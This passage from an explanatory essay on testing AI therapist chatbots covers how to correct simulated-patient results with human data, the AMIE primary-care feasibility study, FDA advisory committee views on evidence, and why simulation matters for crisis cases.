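S stands for simulated results and Y for results with people. The corrected estimate is close to the 62% the developer already had from the human data. The correction is meant to make the estimate more precise, and whether it does depends on how well the simulator predicts individual cases.

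The uncertainty in the corrected figure comes almost entirely from the difference Y − S, because there are so many simulated conversations that chance hardly affects the 80%. If σ_Y and σ_S are the standard deviations of single results and ρ is their correlation across cases, the variance of that difference is

$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_S^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_S$$

Using the human data alone, the variance would be σ_Y². The correction is better only if σ_S² is smaller than 2ρσ_Yσ_S, which means

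$$\rho>\frac{\sigma_S}{2\sigma_Y}=\frac{\sqrt{0.79\times 0.21}}{2\sqrt{0.62\times 0.38}}\approx 0.42$$

Below that correlation, the simulator adds more noise than information, and the developer would do better to ignore it. Later in 2023, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic described a version that avoids this by giving the simulated results less weight when they predict poorly. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points either way, for each method in this example:

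| Correlation between simulated and human results | Human data alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.42 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 |

The gain is modest even when the simulator is good. With success rates of 62% for people and 79% for their simulated versions, the correlation can be at most 0.66, and only if the simulated version succeeds in every case where the person did. The weighted method would then be as precise as about 350 human conversations. In this example, simulation can therefore replace at most about 150 people, however many simulated conversations are run.

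A correlation of 0.42 may also be hard to reach. In a medical-advice study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's success on the same scenarios. A simulator like that would not have made the estimate more precise. Bean and colleagues called for testing with people before release.

The shared cases must also be a random sample of the cases behind the 80%. If all 200 people are adult outpatients, their results can't correct the simulator's error for teenagers. The correction applies to only one version of the therapist, because tuning the therapist may change how much the simulator overrates it. And a method for estimating success rates is of little use for rare disasters. If none of the 200 people comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.5%.

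### From patient actors to a hundred patients

Google's AI doctor, AMIE, is one example of the move from simulation to real patients. Tu and colleagues tested an early version on human actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) then tested a newer version on 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 without medical fine-tuning. Its developers adapted its instructions for the clinic using feedback from clinicians and conversations with simulated patients.

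Patients who had already booked an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE in the five days before it. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and had to step in if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed by the chat, faced possible clinical harm or asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to review everything.

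No physician had to stop a chat. Three times, the supervising physician added something, such as advice on when to seek emergency care or a correction after AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. For the 98 patients who attended, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses had included the final one 90% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 56% of the time.

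Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison favored the clinicians, who could examine the patients and read their medical records. Most of them had also read AMIE's conversation.

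Some results from simulation carried over to real patients better than others. Physicians rated AMIE's conversations even more highly than in the earlier work with actors, though AMIE had also improved since then. Patients gave lower ratings than actors had, and the gap was clearest for trust. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. This makes sense, because an actor describing an invented illness has no secrets to protect. Simulated patients have none either, so a developer should be especially wary of their ratings of trust.

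The study is good evidence that AMIE can take a history from cooperative patients under supervision, but weak evidence about rare harms, since 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Patients also knew a physician was watching, which may have changed their behavior. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, point out that the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

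The patients were also a selected group. They had to speak English and use a laptop or desktop computer, and clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care. People over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent care visits in that period, but the participants were mostly younger. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. Even so, two of the 114 people who started wanted to discuss one of these subjects, although they had booked the appointment for something else. An AI system offered to the public will have users like these whether or not its developer has tested it on them.

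### What the FDA has said

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for views on simulated evidence, but its advisers have mostly asked for trials with people. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss AI therapists. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA's briefing paper for the meeting, notes that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. Most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products, which the agency does not review.

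The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical AI therapist that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA asked what evidence a company should provide before selling it, and whether alternatives such as "benchmarking, model-based evaluation" could demonstrate its benefits and risks. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the question about alternatives but no answer to it.

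According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee's members wanted companies to run trials that compare an AI therapist with something better than a waiting list and exclude as few patients as possible. They wanted trials to measure patients' symptoms, how well they function in daily life, and how often the AI misses a danger. They also favoured proceeding in steps, starting with a clinician overseeing the AI.

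The advisers wanted even more evidence for a version sold without a prescription, including long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. For children and adolescents, they asked for large, well-controlled trials run by specialists. Good results from simulated teenagers would therefore fall far short of the evidence they wanted.

Simulation came up mainly in remarks by outside speakers. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology urged the FDA to require companies to give independent researchers access to their models, so that the researchers could simulate crises. One of them said their simulated personas were for stress-testing unusual cases in the laboratory without real patients' data. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested assessing chatbots in somewhat the way professions assess clinicians, possibly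 with a review of simulated conversations. In these proposals, simulation is one part of an assessment, alongside trials and monitoring after release.

The FDA returned to the subject in August 2026, when it asked for public comments by 19 October on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper covers evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, but the law firm Katten stresses that it is neither policy nor draft guidance. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the paper proposes increasing oversight with a device's autonomy and with the harm a wrong output could do. Devices for patients might need tighter controls than devices for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize errors.

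The paper also proposes evaluating devices by their competencies. That approach might give simulated clients a more formal role, like the one standardized patients have in medical examinations. But medical students who pass those examinations then treat real patients under supervision for years, so the precedent doesn't support releasing an AI therapist on simulated results alone.

### When testing on people would be dangerous

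AMIE's researchers excluded some of the people whom an AI therapist most needs to handle well. No ethics board would let a developer find out by trial and error how a new AI therapist responds to people about to harm themselves. Simulation is most valuable here because the developer can learn about some of the worst failures without exposing anyone to them.

Crises are also hard to study in real conversations because they are rare. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 1% of the Ash conversations they read. At that rate, a developer would need about 10,000 real conversations to see 100 such cases. If the AI therapist mishandled 2% of them, the fault would appear about once in 5,000 conversations, and a person in danger would encounter it. A simulator can run a thousand crisis conversations before release, and at the same failure rate the AI therapist would mishandle about 20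 of them.

Simulators may be least reliable for these clients, which is a good reason to distrust a pass. The test is still worth running because it can expose serious failures. If the AI therapist tells a simulated client where to find a lethal dose of a drug, it doesn't matter much whether a real client would have phrased the question that way.

There are also safer ways to involve people than letting the AI therapist talk to them unsupervised. On a crisis line, a human counsellor could answer as usual while the AI drafts replies that only the researchers see. This tests the AI on real messages from people in distress without putting them at risk, if they have agreed to this use of their messages. It can't show how they would have answered the AI, so the next step would be to let the AI reply while a clinician watches, ready to take over, as in the AMIE study.

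The danger of running trials with suicidal clients doesn't justify releasing an AI therapist to them on simulated results alone. Public release also tests the therapist on suicidal clients, usually with no clinician watching, which is more dangerous than a supervised trial. The developer can keep such clients out of the first release as far as possible and pass any who appear to a human. The therapist has to recognize them for this to work, so that ability is one of the first things to test in simulation.
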